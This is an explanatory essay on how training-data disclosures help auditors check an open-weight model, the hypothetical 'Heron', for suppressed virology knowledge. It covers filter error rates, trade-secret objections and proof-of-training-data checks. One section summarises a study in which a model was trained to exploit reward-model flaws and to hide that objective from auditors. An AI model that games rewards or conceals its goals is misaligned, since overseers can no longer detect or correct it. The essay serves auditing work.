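Suppose a company releases an open-weight model called Heron, which has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Heron scores close to chance on virology questions, but an auditor suspects that it learned virology in pretraining and that safety training suppressed the knowledge. The table shows how more detailed disclosures would help the auditor.

| What the developer discloses | Example | What the auditor can infer |
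|---|---|---|
| A general description | Web pages, scientific papers and synthetic text, "filtered for safety" | Heron may have trained on virology papers |
| Source proportions | 4% scientific papers | Heron trained on about 600 billion tokens of papers, so it probably saw a lot of virology unless the developer filtered it out |
| Filter rules with measured error rates | The filter removed 190,000 hazardous virology documents and caught 380 of 400 in a test | About 10,000 hazardous documents probably remained |
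| A searchable index | Anyone can count how often a phrase occurs | Heron trained on particular papers and statements, if their wording matches |
| The full corpus with training order | Every document, in sequence | How often and how recently Heron saw a fact, and how models trained without it would differ |

The EU summary falls between the first two rows, because it names some sources but not their proportions.

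Source proportions are informative about broad fields. If only one token in a thousand from the scientific papers concerned viruses, Heron would still have been trained on about 600 million tokens on the subject. But the papers' 4% share would be almost the same if a filter had removed every virology paper, so proportions alone can't show that a small subject is missing.

Auditors can use a filter's error rates to estimate how many targeted documents it missed. A filter that catches 380 of 400 test documents has a recall of 95%, so the 190,000 documents it removed were part of an original total of about 200,000, and about 10,000 remained. Because the test used only 400 documents, the number that remained could plausibly be anywhere from about 6,000 to 15,000. The estimate also assumes that the test documents resemble those in the real corpus. The experiments with imperfect filters suggest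 that Heron could learn a good deal from even 10,000 leftover documents.

With an index, the auditor could write one set of test questions about facts that appear hundreds of times in the corpus and another, equally difficult set about facts that never appear. If fine-tuning on unrelated text raised Heron's score only on the first set, Heron probably learned those facts in pretraining. This comparison would partly make up for the lack of a reference model, though an exact search would miss some paraphrases and translations.

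With the full corpus, the auditor could train small models on the same data with and without the virology text. This would measure what the text contributes, at least in models of that size. Knowing the training order would also help, because documents used early tend to affect the final model less than later ones.

Disclosure also affects how the auditor should interpret a failure to elicit the knowledge. Suppose the auditor's methods would reveal suppressed virology knowledge 80% of the time, and they find nothing. If p is the probability, before those tests, that Heron had the knowledge, then afterwards it is

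0.2p / (0.2p + 1 − p)

| What the auditor knew before testing | Probability before | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A well-tested filter removed nearly all the virology text | 10% | 2% |
| Only a general description of the data | 50% | 17% |
| An index contains thousands of virology papers | 95% | 79% |

The starting probabilities and the 80% are invented, and nobody has measured the latter well for real models. But the same failed search would be reassuring in the first case and provide very little reassurance in the third.

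### A test of access to training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic that offers some evidence on how useful access to training data is. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which score outputs during reinforcement learning, even where those scores are wrong. They trained it on generated documents about supposed flaws in reward models and then on examples of exploiting some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that were described in the documents but not included in the examples. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective.

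Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used tools for interpreting the model's activations. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

This is weak evidence about training data alone, because the successful teams also had the weights. Anyone auditing an open-weight model already has the weights, so the most relevant comparison would be between teams with only the weights and teams with both the weights and the training data. The game didn't include that comparison. The training data were also unusually revealing, since they contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit.

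A hidden objective also differs from a hidden capability, because an objective is something a model tends to pursue and a capability is something it can do. A model could know virology without having any goal related to it, or have a harmful goal without the knowledge to achieve it. An objective can cause odd behaviour in many ordinary tasks, which auditors can then try to explain using the training data. Suppressed virology knowledge may have no visible effect until someone asks about viruses and overcomes the suppression. An auditor who found virology papers in Heron's corpus would know what to test for, but would still have to test whether Heron can use that knowledge.

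### Trade secrets, lawsuits and dangerous lists

Companies object that training data are a trade secret. In its California case, xAI argues that competitors could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This argument is most persuasive for exact proportions, which companies may have found through expensive experiments, and much less persuasive for the error rates of a virology filter, which would do little to help a competitor build a better model. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the EU template for letting companies report broad ranges instead of precise quantities.

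Another objection is that disclosure invites lawsuits. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that public summaries could create legal exposure for developers. Orr writes that copyright cases have encouraged companies to be secretive. A developer could avoid some of this risk by disclosing aggregate statistics that don't identify anyone's work, such as the number of hazardous documents removed and the estimated number missed.

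Safety is a better reason to withhold some details. A list of the documents that a filter removed would show people where to find hazardous text. It could make such material much cheaper to collect, and O'Brien and colleagues see collecting it as the main expense in restoring filtered knowledge. A public index poses a similar but smaller risk, because people can search it for dangerous phrases.

Outside auditors could examine the details without publishing them. For Heron, an auditor could work on the developer's computers, run searches and read samples, then report only counts and error rates. The results would be credible only if the auditor chose the searches and samples and was free to publish unfavourable findings. The work would also need a biosecurity specialist, since a general data auditor might not recognise a hazardous paper. Confidential access would still leave some legal risk,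 because a court might order the developer to hand over what the auditor found.

Euractiv reported that the Commission wants to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what developers do with the resulting safety recommendations. However, access to a model gives evaluators much less than access to its training data would, and people can already download open-weight models.

### Checking whether a disclosure is true

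A developer's list of training data can be incomplete even when a court requires it. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta identified nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The remark, made at a hearing, was not a finding that Meta had left anything out. In the EU, the AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether particular works were in the training data.

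An outside auditor can test some claims with little effort. To check Heron's filter, the auditor could collect 300 hazardous documents that the developer has never seen, mix them with harmless ones and run them all through the filter. If the filter removed all 300, its miss rate on similar documents would probably be below 1%. The auditor could check source proportions by drawing a random sample from the corpus. Neither test would show that the developer ran this filter on the whole corpus, or that it trained Heron on this corpus and nothing else. Membership inference could add some evidence about whether Heron was trained on a particular document, but a negative result would be weak evidence that it wasn't.

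Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a stronger kind of check, which they call proof of training data. Its basic version works roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights. It also keeps the code, the settings and a record of the data used between one saved copy and the next.
2. The developer gives the verifier a cryptographic hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record.
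3. The verifier then chooses some stretches of training at random and repeats them, starting from the saved weights and using the recorded data.
4. If the new weights closely match the next saved copy, that stretch passes.
5. The verifier confirms that the last saved copy is the model the developer released. With an open-weight model, anyone can do this.

The researchers added a way for developers to commit in advance to the random numbers used in training, which makes it harder to invent a false training history. They also relied on models temporarily predicting text better just after training on it. If the record lists a document but the next saved copy of the model predicts it no better than before, the developer may not have used it. In their experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on an earlier method, proof of learning.

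Repeating all of the training would cost as much as the original run, so the verifier has to take samples. If the verifier repeats a share f of the stretches and the developer has falsified k of them, the chance of picking at least one false stretch is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Repeating 5% of the training would have a 99% chance of including at least one false stretch if there were 100, but only a 40% chance if there were ten. A developer that had put all of Heron's undeclared virology papers into a single stretch would have a 95% chance of avoiding this check.

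A verifier who reruns the part of training that included undeclared documents might still miss them. Repeating a large training run often doesn't reproduce the weights exactly, because tiny rounding differences accumulate, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. A few undeclared documents might change the weights by less than that tolerance, and the backdoor experiments show that such a small addition can matter.

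Even a perfect proof would establish only which data the developer used. Auditors would still have to search those data for virology, and their searches would miss some documents. Heron might also have inferred facts that no document states. The proof depends on records that the developer has to start keeping before training, and nobody can create them afterwards for models already released without them.
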